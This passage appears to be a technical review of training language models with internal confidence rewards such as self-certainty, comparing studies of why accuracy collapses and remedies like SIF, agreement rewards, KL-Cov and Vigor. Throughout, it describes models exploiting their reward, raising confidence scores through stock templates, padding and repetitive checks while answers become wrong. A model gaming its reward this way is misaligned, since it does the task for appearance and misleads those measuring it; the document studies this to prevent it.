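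Replacing ordinary entropy with the Rényi version made little difference to peak accuracy, which went from 52.2% to 52.1% on Qwen3-1.7B and from 60.7% to 59.9% on Qwen3-8B. With the longer token limit, the Rényi version was ahead by 1.2 points. But both measures nearly ignore very unlikely tokens, so the comparison doesn't test a reward that counts them fully. It also concerns peak accuracy, so it is weak evidence about how long each reward works before training collapses.

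The explanation based on unlikely tokens is therefore a conjecture. Researchers could test it with a family of divergences that changes gradually from one reward to the other:

$$D_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\Big(|V|^{\alpha-1}\sum_j p_j^{\alpha} - 1\Big).$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,U)$, which is equivalent to the entropy reward. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, it becomes $\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p)$, or self-certainty. Lower values of $\alpha$ give unlikely tokens more influence. Training copies of one model with different values of $\alpha$, with the reward always averaged over tokens, would show whether collapse comes later as $\alpha$ falls. Each value would need several runs, because the timing of collapse may vary by chance.

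An easier test would be to train on the version of self-certainty that Zhou and colleagues measured, which covers only the 20 most likely tokens. If a model trained on this version collapsed as early as one trained on an entropy reward, and a model trained on the full score collapsed later, the delay would probably be due to the thousands of remaining tokens.

### A better signal or a weaker push

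Another explanation, from Zhao and colleagues, is that entropy is a weaker signal of confidence than self-certainty. Self-certainty was better than entropy at picking out the correct responses to a given problem in Kang and colleagues' best-of-N experiments, and in three of the five models that Zhou and colleagues tested. A reward that more often favours correct responses could take longer to damage a model.

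He and colleagues tracked a similar measure during training, the share of groups in which the response with the highest reward was correct. This share stayed higher with self-certainty than with the entropy rewards. But it would fall in any collapsing run, because some groups would contain no correct responses, so a drop could be either a cause of collapse or a result of it. For the other certainty-based rewards, they also tracked the correlation between reward and correctness. For self-certainty they tracked response length instead, so the comparison that would test this explanation most directly is missing.

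Self-certainty may instead last longer because it changes the model more slowly. In the tuning experiments by He and colleagues, sampling 16 or more responses per problem led to earlier collapse with the entropy rewards. With self-certainty, performance remained stable at every group size but improved little. Splitting each batch into smaller ones, so that the model is updated several times between rounds of sampling, also led to early collapse with the entropy rewards but made little difference with self-certainty.

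The effect of temperature is also consistent with self-certainty pushing the model toward low entropy less strongly than the entropy rewards do. Sampling at a temperature of 1.2 makes the model's choices more varied. This delayed collapse and allowed gradual improvement with the entropy rewards, but with self-certainty the model's entropy stayed high and its accuracy was lower than at a temperature of 1.0. A KL penalty prevented eventual collapse only with self-certainty, as one might expect if the penalty had a weaker push to counteract.

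He and colleagues say self-certainty is more robust because it compares distributions instead of relying on explicit probability estimates. That explanation seems unlikely, since entropy also depends on the whole distribution and both can be computed from the same logits.

If self-certainty pushes the model more weakly than an entropy reward does, the reason would have to be that its advantages point in a less consistent direction. Smaller rewards can't explain it, because GRPO gives the advantages the same spread whatever the scale of the scores. If much of the variation in self-certainty comes from unlikely tokens that have little to do with the text, part of each advantage acts like random noise. Updates from different groups would then partly cancel out, which would slow both the improvement and the damage. The weight on unlikely tokens would therefore delay collapse by adding noise to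 the reward, not by protecting useful choices.

The results from Zhao and colleagues fit less well with slow learning. With identical settings, the 3B model reached a similar peak with self-certainty and entropy rewards, and training with Intuitor brought faster improvement than training with a verifier over the first ten updates. Learning speed may depend on the model, since the evidence for slow learning comes from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the evidence against it from Qwen2.5 models.

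Researchers could test whether speed explains the difference by lowering the learning rate for the entropy reward until its early gains matched those from self-certainty. They could also compare the two models at equal KL divergence from the starting model. If accuracy then lasted as long before falling with the entropy reward, speed would explain most of self-certainty's advantage, and a lower learning rate could provide the same benefit. If accuracy still fell sooner with entropy, the two rewards would have to differ in which responses they reinforce.

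## What happens when training continues?

Under an internal reward, accuracy usually rises for tens of updates, then levels off and falls, while the reward keeps rising. Zhao and colleagues did not see this drop in accuracy in their main self-certainty runs. They report that scoring with the current model stops the model from exploiting the reward, and they see potential for training on larger datasets. Other groups then trained longer or started from different models, and many of their runs collapsed.

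### How general is the fall?

He et al. first studied the pattern with a majority-vote reward. They trained two copies of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, rewarding one for matching the majority answer and the other for matching the correct answer. On three sets of competition problems, the majority-vote copy at first matched or beat the other. Later, its responses increasingly agreed with one another while its accuracy fell.

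Runs eventually degraded under nearly all the settings in their tuning experiments, across all five rewards, so poor settings were not to blame. They then combined the choices that stabilised training most in one longer run, which collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the data. They do not name the reward for this run, but the majority vote is the default in that part of their study, so the 1,000-update figure probably does not describe self-certainty.

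He et al. conclude that collapse is a basic limit of internal rewards and that better tuning only delays it. Their evidence is weaker for self-certainty than for the majority vote, because the self-certainty runs they compared lasted one pass, about 265 updates, and declined slowly without collapsing.

### Rising certainty, falling accuracy

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* provides stronger evidence on self-certainty. It trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor on MATH. Between updates 30 and 80, validation accuracy fell from 73.4% to zero, while mean self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 and token entropy fell from 0.096 to 0.028. A rise of 6.5 in self-certainty means that the geometric mean of the token probabilities across the vocabulary fell by a factor of about 670. Most of that change must have come from tokens the model was already very unlikely to write.

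Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct followed the same course. Its mean self-certainty rose from 33.3 to 36.0 between updates 20 and 40, and its validation accuracy also fell to zero. The researchers cite two other 2026 papers. Ghimire and colleagues report early gains followed by decline, and Jang, Lee and Kim report entropy collapse under self-certainty.

Someone without an answer key who kept only Qwen checkpoints with a mean self-certainty above 58 would reject the one that solved 73% of the problems and keep the one that solved none. Zhao and colleagues found that, after training, self-certainty separated right answers from wrong ones well. But they tested a model that still solved problems, so their result doesn't show that the separation would last through a longer run.

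### Short templates and repeated checks

Joarder and colleagues trained models with Intuitor on MATH for up to 340 updates and tested them every 20 updates. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 72.9% accuracy on GSM8K after 40 updates, then fell to 64.8% after 80, 44.9% after 140, 22.4% after 160 and zero from update 200 onwards. Its responses shrank from about 990 tokens to about 100. By the end, the model wrote short stock texts with high confidence whatever the problem, and none of its GSM8K responses contained a readable answer.

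The model's token entropy had dropped from 2.4 to 0.08 by update 60, well before the failure. Accuracy was still close to its peak then, so a model could evidently solve most of the problems even when its entropy was very low.

Self-certainty is averaged over tokens, so it depends on the proportion of uncertain tokens rather than their number. Joarder and colleagues suggest that it favours short responses because these contain fewer uncertain tokens, but that reasoning would fit a reward that sums over tokens. A memorised template can still score well because each token is easy to predict from the ones before it, whereas a real solution contains choices that depend on the problem, such as which equation to write next.

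They repeated the experiment on three other models. The table gives greedy accuracy on GSM8K in percent.

| Model | Best accuracy | Update of best | First test below half of best | Final accuracy | Last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72.9 | 40 | 160 | 0.0 | 340 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 82.5 | 40 | 280 | 0.0 | 340 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.5 | 20 | 100 | 0.0 | 240 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 76.0 | 40 | None | 61.5 | 200 |

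Models trained with correct answers on the same schedules kept at least 97% of their best GSM8K accuracy, so the length of training alone did not cause the collapses. But each row comes from a single run, and the exact timing could differ in another.

From update 120 onwards, the 7B model got every GSM8K problem wrong in all 8 sampled responses and every MATH500 problem wrong in all 16. Sharpening alone doesn't explain this failure, because it would have kept the correct answers that the model already favoured.

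Joarder and colleagues say the 7B model lost its mathematical reasoning, but a zero score can also mean that the model no longer responds properly to one kind of prompt. Their 3B model ended at 0.0% on GSM8K but still scored 28.0% on MMLU-Pro, down from a peak of 39.3%. They attribute the difference to MMLU-Pro's fixed list of options. However, that test also used worked examples and a different prompt format than training did, so the template may have depended partly on the training prompt. Giving the collapsed model GSM8K problems with worked examples would help distinguish between the two explanations.

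Collapse took a different form in the selective-feedback study's Qwen3-1.7B run. The researchers asked checkpoints from this run for the sum of the proper divisors of the sum of the proper divisors of 284. The proper divisors of 284 (its divisors smaller than 284) are 1, 2, 4, 71 and 142, which add up to 220. The proper divisors of 220 add up to 284, so the correct answer is 284.

After 20 updates, the model solved the problem in 2,691 tokens. After 115 it wrote 3,641 tokens, in which it worked out that 284 divided by 2 is 142, left 142 off its list, checked the list several times without noticing, and got 78 instead of 220. The mean self-certainty of the response was higher, at 101.6 compared with 93.7. (Both figures are well above the training averages, probably because the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.6.)

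The responses also became more repetitive. On ten MATH500 problems, the most frequent word made up 9.1% of an average response at the best checkpoint and 11.5% at the last one.

The divisor example used a limit of 8,192 tokens, but training used 3,072. If validation used the training limit, it would have cut off the later response before its final answer. Some of the measured fall to zero may therefore come from cut-off responses, although the model's reasoning in this example was also wrong.

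A short template and a long series of checks both consist mostly of predictable tokens, so either can raise the average self-certainty across tokens. The starting model may influence which one appears. Qwen2.5-1.5B was a base model that often repeated itself, while this version of Qwen3-1.7B wrote long solutions and scored 88% on GSM8K before training.

### Certainty within a response

A mean can hide large differences between tokens. In a response of four tokens, scores of 50, 50, 60 and 60 have a mean of 55, and so do scores of 40, 60, 60 and 60. The second response has one much less certain token, which might be the step that decides the answer. The selective-feedback researchers measured this spread with the variance within each response,

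$$v_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}(c_{i,t} - \bar{c}_i)^2,$$

where $c_{i,t}$ is the self-certainty at position $t$ of response $i$ and $\bar{c}_i$ is the mean over its $T_i$ positions. The variance is 25 for the first set of scores and 75 for the second.

During Intuitor training, the variance rose above its starting level in all three of the researchers' models, then stayed high or fluctuated. They infer that a higher mean doesn't imply a uniform rise across tokens.

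That is correct, but a rise in variance can also result from a change in scale. Mean self-certainty in the Qwen3-1.7B run rose by about 12% between updates 30 and 80. If every token's score had risen by 12%, the variance would have grown by 25% without any change in the relative spread. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean would correct for this.

A second diagnostic more directly tests which tokens matter. The researchers sorted each response's token scores from highest to lowest and trained a separate model on each of five bands, using the band's mean score as the reward. In a 1,000-token response, the top band contains the 100 most certain tokens, wherever they occur.

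| Band of ranked tokens | Validation accuracy during training |
|---|---|
| Top 10% | Rises quickly, then falls substantially |
| Middle, 45–55% | Reaches a high peak |
| Bottom 10% | Keeps more of its early gain and ends near 60% |

They also tried the bands at 20–30% and 70–80%. The contrast between the top and bottom bands suggests that rewarding certainty where the model is already most certain is especially harmful in a long training run. Those tokens probably include the later pieces of words and copied numbers, and certainty about them is little evidence that the reasoning is sound. The bottom band covers the positions where the model is least certain, so a response can't score well on it by being certain only about the easy parts.

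Padding can still raise a reward based on the bottom band. Because the band is a percentage of the response's tokens, adding 300 predictable tokens to a 300-token solution doubles the band from 30 tokens to 60. The extra 30 rank higher than the original 30, so the band's mean rises even though the solution hasn't improved.

### How bounded updates can still lead to collapse

Standardised advantages can't exceed a fixed size, but this limit doesn't necessarily protect Intuitor from runaway training. The selective-feedback paper proves this by constructing a very simple model that improves and then collapses.

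Their model writes two tokens. The first is B, C or W, with starting probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, and the response is correct only if it begins with C. The distribution for the second token depends on the first and stays fixed during training. It is further from uniform after C than after B, and further still after W. As a result, the self-certainty score of a response that begins with C is always 1 higher than that of one that begins with B, and 1 lower than that of one that begins with W.

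The first position adds the same amount to every response's score, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. Without a KL penalty, training then changes the probability of a first token $b$ according to

$$p_\theta(b) = \frac{p_0(b)\,e^{d_b\theta}}{\sum_{b'}p_0(b')\,e^{d_{b'}\theta}}, \qquad d_B = 0,\; d_C = 1,\; d_W = 2,$$

where $p_0$ is the starting distribution and $\theta$ grows from zero without limit. The table gives the probabilities in percent as training proceeds.

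| $\theta$ | B, wrong | C, correct | W, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 19.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 57.5 | 37.1 | 5.3 |
| 2.19 | 24.2 | 51.5 | 24.2 |
| 3 | 9.2 | 44.1 | 46.6 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 11.3 | 88.4 |

Early in training, the correct response, C, becomes more likely, while B, the common wrong response with the lowest score, becomes less likely. W, another wrong response, is rare at first, but its probability grows faster than C's and it eventually becomes the most likely. Greedy decoding therefore gives B at first, then C, then W. Average self-certainty keeps rising while accuracy falls.

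The early improvement is real, and the ranking of the three responses never changes. Collapse requires only a rare kind of wrong response that scores higher than the correct ones. In a language model, templates and repeated checks could plausibly be such responses, although the researchers present the construction as a simplified illustration, not a description of a language model.

The example also helps explain why a weak KL penalty may not be enough. With $d_b$ as a fixed reward, the best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ has the same formula, with $\theta = 1/\beta$. Its accuracy peaks when $\beta$ is about 0.46. When $\beta$ is 0.005, $\theta$ is 200 and W has practically all the probability. GRPO rescales the scores, so these values don't carry over to Intuitor. But the optimum under a penalty can still be far past the point where accuracy peaks, and a short run would not come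 close to it.

### Why did the original runs look stable?

The next table compares self-certainty runs from four studies. All used MATH except the last, which used DAPO-17k.

| Study | Model | Responses per update | Learning rate | $\beta$ | Updates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 896 | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 0.005 | 58 | Ends near its best |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 896 | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 0.01 | 117 | Ends well above its start |
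| Joarder and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 882 | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 0.005 | 340 | Below half its best by 280 |
| Joarder and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 882 | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 0.005 | 240 | Zero from 100 |
| *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* | Qwen3-1.7B | 512 | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 0.005 | 115 | Zero by 80 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 512 by default | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 0 by default | About 265 | Slow decline |

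For Qwen2.5-3B, run length explains most of the disagreement, since the other settings are nearly the same. After 160 updates in the longer run, the model still scored 73.3% on GSM8K, compared with a best of 82.5%. Zhao and colleagues also trained this model for two passes, or about 116 updates, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Both of their runs ended long before the point where the longer run collapsed.

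The difference in run length matters even more because, in both studies, the learning rate declines along a cosine curve that reaches its minimum at the end of the run. At update 58, the original run had almost stopped changing the weights, while the learning rate in the 340-update run was still above 90% of its peak. A flat accuracy curve at the end of a short run may therefore reflect a low learning rate as well as a stable reward.

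Different training settings are a simpler explanation for the 7B disagreement. Joarder and colleagues reused the 3B settings, including the learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, which Zhao and colleagues had already found too high for a 7B model and lowered to $1\times10^{-6}$. The later collapse confirms that the 3B settings fail at 7B, but it doesn't show how long a 7B model would remain stable at the lower rate.

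Run length can't explain the Qwen3-1.7B result. That model reached zero within 80 updates of 64 problems each, less than one pass through MATH. In *No Free Lunch*, the same model still solved 53.2% of MATH500 after 80 updates with the same $\beta$ and twice as many responses per update. A difference in the prompt, learning rate or batch size could be responsible. $\beta$ was 0.005 in the original 3B run and in most of the collapses, so a penalty of that strength doesn't guarantee stability.

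Zhao and colleagues' early failures involved a base model unused to the chat format, incomplete questions, a 7B model that went on to unrelated problems, and too high a learning rate. In all of these cases except the learning rate, the model readily writes text that doesn't answer the question. If such text scores highest in its group, the first updates reinforce it. In the three-token example, this would mean that W starts out common instead of rare, so the model may collapse without improving first. The learning rate affects how fast it collapses. Cleaner data usually reversed the failures caused by incomplete questions.

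### Small training sets

When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a majority-vote reward, stability depended strongly on the number of different training problems. They used random subsets of DAPO-17k, with 32 problems per update and 600 updates in every run. Training stayed stable on subsets of 32 and 128 problems but collapsed on subsets of 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384. They repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, and the 32-problem runs never collapsed while the 512-problem runs always did.

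The model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and only about once in the largest, so repetition did not cause the collapse. He et al. suggest that a small set leads the model to memorise particular problems without changing its general behaviour. In support, they report a KL divergence from the starting model of only 0.057 after 600 updates on 32 problems, and about twice that on 512.

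This evidence is indirect. The divergence was measured on each run's own training problems, so it doesn't show how much the model changed elsewhere. Training on small sets also improved accuracy on competition problems outside those sets, which memorisation alone would not do.

Another possible explanation is the majority-vote reward. On 32 problems, the model's responses soon agreed almost completely. When all the responses in a group agree, their advantages are zero, and because these runs had no KL penalty, such a group contributed nothing to the update. Training on a small set may therefore have stopped by itself before it did much damage.

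Self-certainty has no such stopping point, because its scores almost never tie. If small sets are protected because the votes become unanimous, they should not have that protection under self-certainty. He et al. tested set size only with majority votes, so this remains an open question.

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* reports the closest self-certainty experiment, which used Intuitor to train Qwen3-1.7B for 40 updates on unlabelled benchmark questions. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 73.0% to 78.2% at an intermediate checkpoint and then fell to 75.3%. Accuracy on the four other benchmarks also fell between those checkpoints, dropping below its starting level on two of them. MATH500 has 500 problems, close to the size at which majority voting became unstable, so the experiment provides little evidence about sets of 32 or 128.

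### Does the time of collapse predict anything?

He and colleagues also found a use for collapse. They define the Model Collapse Step as the update at which reward accuracy falls below 1% during majority-vote training. Reward accuracy is the share of responses whose majority-vote reward matches a verifier's. It can fall below 1% only if nearly all the responses to nearly every problem agree on a wrong answer.

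They measured the step at which each of seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families collapsed. They also trained each model for one pass through DAPO-17k with correct answers and recorded its improvement on AIME 2024. Models that collapsed later tended to gain more from the correct answers. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 before training did.

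Their explanation is that a model lasts longer when its confidence agrees better with correctness at the start, and that the same quality helps it learn from a verifier. A developer could then use a quick collapse test to choose a base model. To speed up the test, they updated the model after every problem in a batch, which made the models collapse sooner but left their ranking fairly stable. The seven models then collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 updates. They estimate that this took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven with correct answers.

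Three of the seven models collapsed almost at once, and the other four lasted more than 100 updates. With so few models, much of the correlation could come from the difference between these two groups, so the test may be better at rejecting poor candidates than at ranking good ones.

He et al. say that the test doesn't need correct answers, but they define reward accuracy by comparing each reward with a verifier's. Someone without answers could instead watch for complete agreement among responses, but this would not show whether the answer they agreed on was correct.

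The seven-model experiment did not test the prediction with self-certainty as the reward, but the runs by Joarder and colleagues allow a rough comparison between two models. On GSM8K, training with correct answers raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 1.7% to a best of 74.9%, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base from 45.2% to 84.2%. When trained on self-certainty instead, the 1.5B model fell below half its best score by update 160, while the Qwen3 model had not done so after 200 updates. The model that gained more from correct answers therefore declined sooner, the opposite of the majority-vote pattern. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because much of the 1.5B model's gain probably came from learning the answer format. Repeating the seven-model experiment with self-certainty would test the prediction properly.

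## Which changes delay or prevent the collapse?

In the three-token example, training collapses because a rare kind of wrong response scores higher than the correct ones and training lasts long enough for it to replace them. A remedy could lower the scores of such responses, slow their spread, or stop training before they become common.

### Comparing certainty across the whole response

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* proposes a method, SIF, that still computes self-certainty for every token. It rewards a response for being more certain than the other responses at most levels, from its most certain tokens to its least certain ones. SIF doesn't average the scores over the response, because very high scores on easy tokens can hide low scores elsewhere.

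For each problem, the model writes eight responses. The program excludes those shorter than 550 tokens from both the comparison and the update. It sorts each remaining response's token scores from highest to lowest, places ten windows of 100 tokens at even intervals along the sorted list, and averages the scores in each window. One response beats another if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten windows. A response that beats at least three-quarters of the other remaining responses gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The program skips any group whose rewards are all equal, and GRPO turns the remaining rewards into advantages.

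A smaller version has four responses of six tokens each. Each response is split into three windows of two tokens, and a win requires two windows. If the sorted scores of response Q are 62, 58, 52, 48, 32 and 28, its window averages are 60, 50 and 30.

| Response | Top window | Middle window | Bottom window | Mean | Rivals beaten | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 93 | 42 | 15 | 50.0 | 1 | 0 |
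| Q | 60 | 50 | 30 | 46.7 | 3 | 1 |
| R | 56 | 45 | 23 | 41.3 | 2 | 0 |
| S | 53 | 40 | 22 | 38.3 | 0 | 0 |

P has the highest mean because of its top window, so Intuitor would give it the largest advantage, 1.30. Under SIF, P beats only S and gets an advantage of −0.58, while Q gets 1.73.

In the full version, at most two of the eight responses can get the reward. A winner has to beat at least six of the other seven, so three winners would have to beat one another in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. This is impossible, because if A beats B and B beats C in eight windows each, A is ahead of C in at least six. If no response wins, every reward is 0 and the program skips the group, but Intuitor almost never skips one.

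The length requirement prevents SIF from reinforcing templates of about 100 tokens, but the comparison doesn't rule out padding. Suppose a model adds very predictable text to a 700-token solution without changing the original tokens' scores. The 100 least certain tokens stay the same, so the bottom window is tied, but the other nine averages rise and the padded response beats the original.

The next table adds SIF to the researchers' comparison on 12 mathematics and science benchmarks and gives average accuracy in percent. The Intuitor and verifier scores again come from the checkpoints with the best validation accuracy. The SIF scores come from the final checkpoint, after 115 updates, so no answer key was needed to choose it.

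| Model | Before training | Intuitor, best | SIF, final | Verifier, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.02 | 34.48 | 39.19 | 36.09 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.18 | 43.46 | 45.29 | 43.81 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.68 | 24.91 | 26.17 | 27.55 |

### Which parts of SIF matter?

Neither a binary reward alone nor discarding random responses prevented the collapse. For the binary reward, the researchers gave 1 to the two responses with the highest mean self-certainty and 0 to the other six. Qwen3-1.7B reached a validation accuracy of 75.9% after 20 updates, above Intuitor's peak of 73.4%, but ended at 6.1%. When they discarded random responses from Intuitor's updates, final accuracy was zero with 10% discarded and 15.1% with 40% discarded.

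Another experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B for 40 updates on unlabelled benchmark questions, with parts of SIF removed. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 47.24% with the full method, 46.75% without windows, 45.44% without the threshold for beating other responses, and 42.70% with Intuitor. The version without windows rewards any response whose mean self-certainty exceeds that of at least three-quarters of the others. In a group of eight, it rewards the top two, which is effectively the same reward that led to collapse on MATH.

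That reward accounted for most of SIF's advantage over Intuitor in the 40-update experiment. The windows, the length requirement and the skipped groups therefore seem to affect how long the gains last more than how large they are at first. But the two experiments used different training questions, and neither isolates the effect of each of these three parts.

In a further test, adding only the length requirement to Intuitor raised its final accuracy from 62.7% to 65.2%, while SIF reached 72.7%. This is a weaker test of collapse, because Intuitor's accuracy fell only 7 points from its peak, whereas the same model's accuracy fell to zero elsewhere in the paper.

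### Was the verifier baseline well tuned?

SIF outperformed verifier-based training on both Qwen models, but the settings may not have suited verifier-based training. All methods used a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, a KL penalty of 0.005 and a single pass through MATH, which are close to the settings Zhao and colleagues used for Intuitor on small models. The SIF paper describes no separate tuning for verifier-based training, which might also have benefited from a longer run. In longer runs by Joarder and colleagues, verifier-trained models reached their best GSM8K accuracy after 160 updates at 1.5B parameters and 260 at 3B.

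Response length may also contribute to SIF's lead. Training and testing both limited responses to 3,072 tokens, so a model that finishes sooner completes more answers within the limit. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a reward for shorter responses alone beat a verifier on Qwen3-1.7B. SIF's scores on that model fit this explanation. SIF led the verifier 46.7% to 40.5% on a set of olympiad problems, which tend to need long solutions, but trailed 83.6% to 88.2% on GSM8K, where solutions are short.

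SIF led on all 12 benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so there is no similar sign that length was responsible. The comparison would be fairer if the verifier run had its own learning rate, more updates and a higher token limit.

### Adding agreement between answers

Joarder and colleagues keep mean self-certainty as one reward and add a second for agreement among the seven responses the model writes to each problem. Each response's agreement reward is the share of readable answers that match its own. If four responses end in 12, two end in 15 and one has no answer, the rewards are 4/6, 2/6 and 0 before the bonus. The agreement reward also includes this small bonus, which is for putting the answer in a box. A confident template that never reaches an answer gets no agreement reward.

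The two rewards have very different scales. Agreement lies between 0 and 1, while self-certainty can differ by several points within a group. Joarder and colleagues therefore standardise each reward separately and then average the results. When they instead added the raw rewards and standardised the sum, self-certainty dominated the updates, and accuracy on GSM8K after 280 updates was 46.5%, compared with 67.2% for separate standardisation.

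Even with separate standardisation, the agreement reward can't always counteract the self-certainty reward. If all seven responses agree, or none contains an answer, the agreement rewards are equal, so their advantages are zero and self-certainty alone determines the direction of the update. This could explain why adding agreement delayed the smallest model's collapse in the experiments but didn't prevent it.

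### Restraining a few tokens

The third part of the method, KL-Cov, limits changes to the tokens expected to reduce entropy most. For each token $i$ in a batch, the program computes

$$\big(\log p_i - \overline{\log p}\big)\big(A_i - \bar{A}\big),$$

where $p_i$ is the token's probability, $A_i$ is the advantage of its response, and the bars are averages over the batch. The product is large and positive for a likely token in a response with a high advantage, and for an unlikely token in a response with a low one. Making the first more likely or the second less likely tends to concentrate the distribution.

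For the 2% of tokens with the largest products, the program replaces clipping with a penalty, $\beta_{\text{cov}}\,|\log c_i|$, where $c_i$ is the probability ratio that clipping would otherwise limit. The penalty grows as the ratio moves away from 1. The other 98% of tokens get the usual clipped update.

The unlikely tokens probably make up most of this 2%. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.3 and the average advantage is zero. A token with probability 0.99 in a response with advantage 1.5 has a product of about 0.4, while a token with probability 0.01 in a response with advantage −1.5 has a product of about 6.5. KL-Cov would then mainly slow the loss of rare choices.

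The table shows what happened when Joarder and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with different combinations of these parts. Accuracies are in percent.

| Training | GSM8K: best | GSM8K: final | MATH500: best | MATH500: final | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 72.9 | 0.0 | 51.4 | 0.0 | 340 |
| Self-certainty and KL-Cov | 72.6 | Below 1 | 51.2 | Below 1 | 280 |
| Agreement | 75.0 | 0.0 | 55.6 | 1.4 | 280 |
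| Both rewards | 73.2 | 1.1 | 53.6 | 2.4 | 340 |
| Both rewards and KL-Cov | 73.0 | 64.9 | 55.0 | 50.6 | 340 |
| Verifier | 74.9 | 73.2 | 59.0 | 56.0 | 340 |

With agreement alone, GSM8K accuracy fell from 71.8% to zero between updates 120 and 140. The model wrote increasingly long, varied text that led to the same few answers, whereas self-certainty produced short templates. With both rewards, accuracy collapsed between updates 240 and 260. Only the full method avoided collapse, although its accuracy declined slowly from 68.3% at update 160 to 64.9% at the end.

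The full method held up better on larger and newer models. Qwen2.5-3B kept 95% of its best GSM8K accuracy after 340 updates, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base kept 98% after 200. Qwen2.5-7B reached its best accuracy, 91.5%, at the end of its 240-update run, compared with 91.7% for the verifier. At 3B, the two rewards without KL-Cov also avoided a full collapse, but MATH500 accuracy fell from 64.6% to 47.4%, while the full method finished at 62.2%.

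It is less clear whether the KL-Cov penalty itself prevents the collapse. Joarder and colleagues obtained similar results with $\beta_{\text{cov}}$ at 0.0005, 0.05 and 0.1, which they take as a sign of robustness. At 0.0005, however, the penalty's effect on a token is typically more than a thousand times smaller than the effect of the token's advantage, and it isn't obvious how so weak a penalty could prevent collapse. They also ran each setting only once, so chance could partly explain when the run without KL-Cov collapsed. Repeated runs with $\beta_{\text{cov}}$ set to zero and the same tokens still exempt from clipping would help show whether the penalty matters.

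The method is also less general than self-certainty, because the program has to check whether two answers are the same. Joarder and colleagues suggest grouping open-ended answers by meaning, but they didn't test this.

### Rewarding small gradients

*Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (Wen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces self-certainty with a reward based on gradients. For each response, the method, Vigor, computes the gradient of the tokens' average negative log-probability with respect to the model's weights. It gives higher rewards to responses whose gradient has a smaller norm, or vector length.

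Vigor rewards small gradient norms, which gives long responses an unfair advantage unless the norm is corrected for length. The gradient is an average over tokens whose contributions partly cancel, so its norm shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ for a response of $T$ tokens. Wen and colleagues measured an average norm of about 180 for responses of 250 tokens and 90 for responses of 1,000. Multiplying by $\sqrt{T}$ gives about 2,850 in both cases. Vigor therefore multiplies each norm by $\sqrt{T}$, ranks the responses by the result, and assigns evenly spaced rewards from −1 for the largest to 1 for the smallest. Without the correction, Qwen2.5-3B wrote ever longer responses and its GSM8K accuracy fell to 0.08%, though the 7B model's accuracy fell by less than a point.

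Wen and colleagues suggest that a reward based on the weights, such as Vigor, is harder to exploit than one based on next-token distributions, but the two are closely related. At each position, the gradient of the negative log-likelihood with respect to the logits is the next-token distribution minus a vector with a 1 for the sampled token and zeros elsewhere. With a two-token vocabulary, the norm of this gradient is 0.71 when the sampled token has a probability of 0.5 and 0.014 when it has a probability of 0.99. Vigor therefore also rewards confidence, specifically in the tokens that the model sampled.

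There is good evidence that the score identifies better responses to the *same* problem, at least early in training. Qwen2.5-3B generated eight responses to each problem, which were ranked by this score. After 10 updates, the top-ranked responses were correct 70.5% of the time and the bottom-ranked ones 52.7%. After 20 updates, these figures were 72.3% and 63.4%.

In a run of 198 updates on the 7B model, accuracy drifted down with Intuitor but stayed stable with Vigor. The 3B model's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 59.1% with Vigor, 57.1% with Intuitor and 59.2% with a verifier. The 7B model averaged 69.8%, 66.5% and 67.1%, respectively. The 3B model's score on MMLU-Pro fell from 36.9% to 32.7% with Vigor and to 24.5% with Intuitor. When Wen and colleagues trained the 3B model on programming problems, Intuitor scored higher than Vigor on the code benchmarks, 25.4% to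 23.6%.

Vigor's advantage over Intuitor only partly held in the SIF researchers' tests. Vigor scored slightly higher than Intuitor on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B but lower on Qwen3-1.7B, and it reduced Llama's average from 24.7% to 21.6% even at its best checkpoint. Between the middle and end of the Qwen3-1.7B runs, accuracy on the training problems fell from 73.2% to 65.4% with Vigor, from 68.6% to 24.6% with Intuitor, and from 75.2% to 71.1% with SIF. Vigor therefore seems to slow the decline on this model without stopping it.

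Calculating a separate gradient for each response also takes extra compute. Training the 7B model for 66 updates took 28.7 GPU-hours with Vigor and 20.6 with the verifier. Intuitor took 31.7, probably because its responses were longer. A version of Vigor that uses only the gradient of the model's output layer took 22.3.

### Adding verified answers

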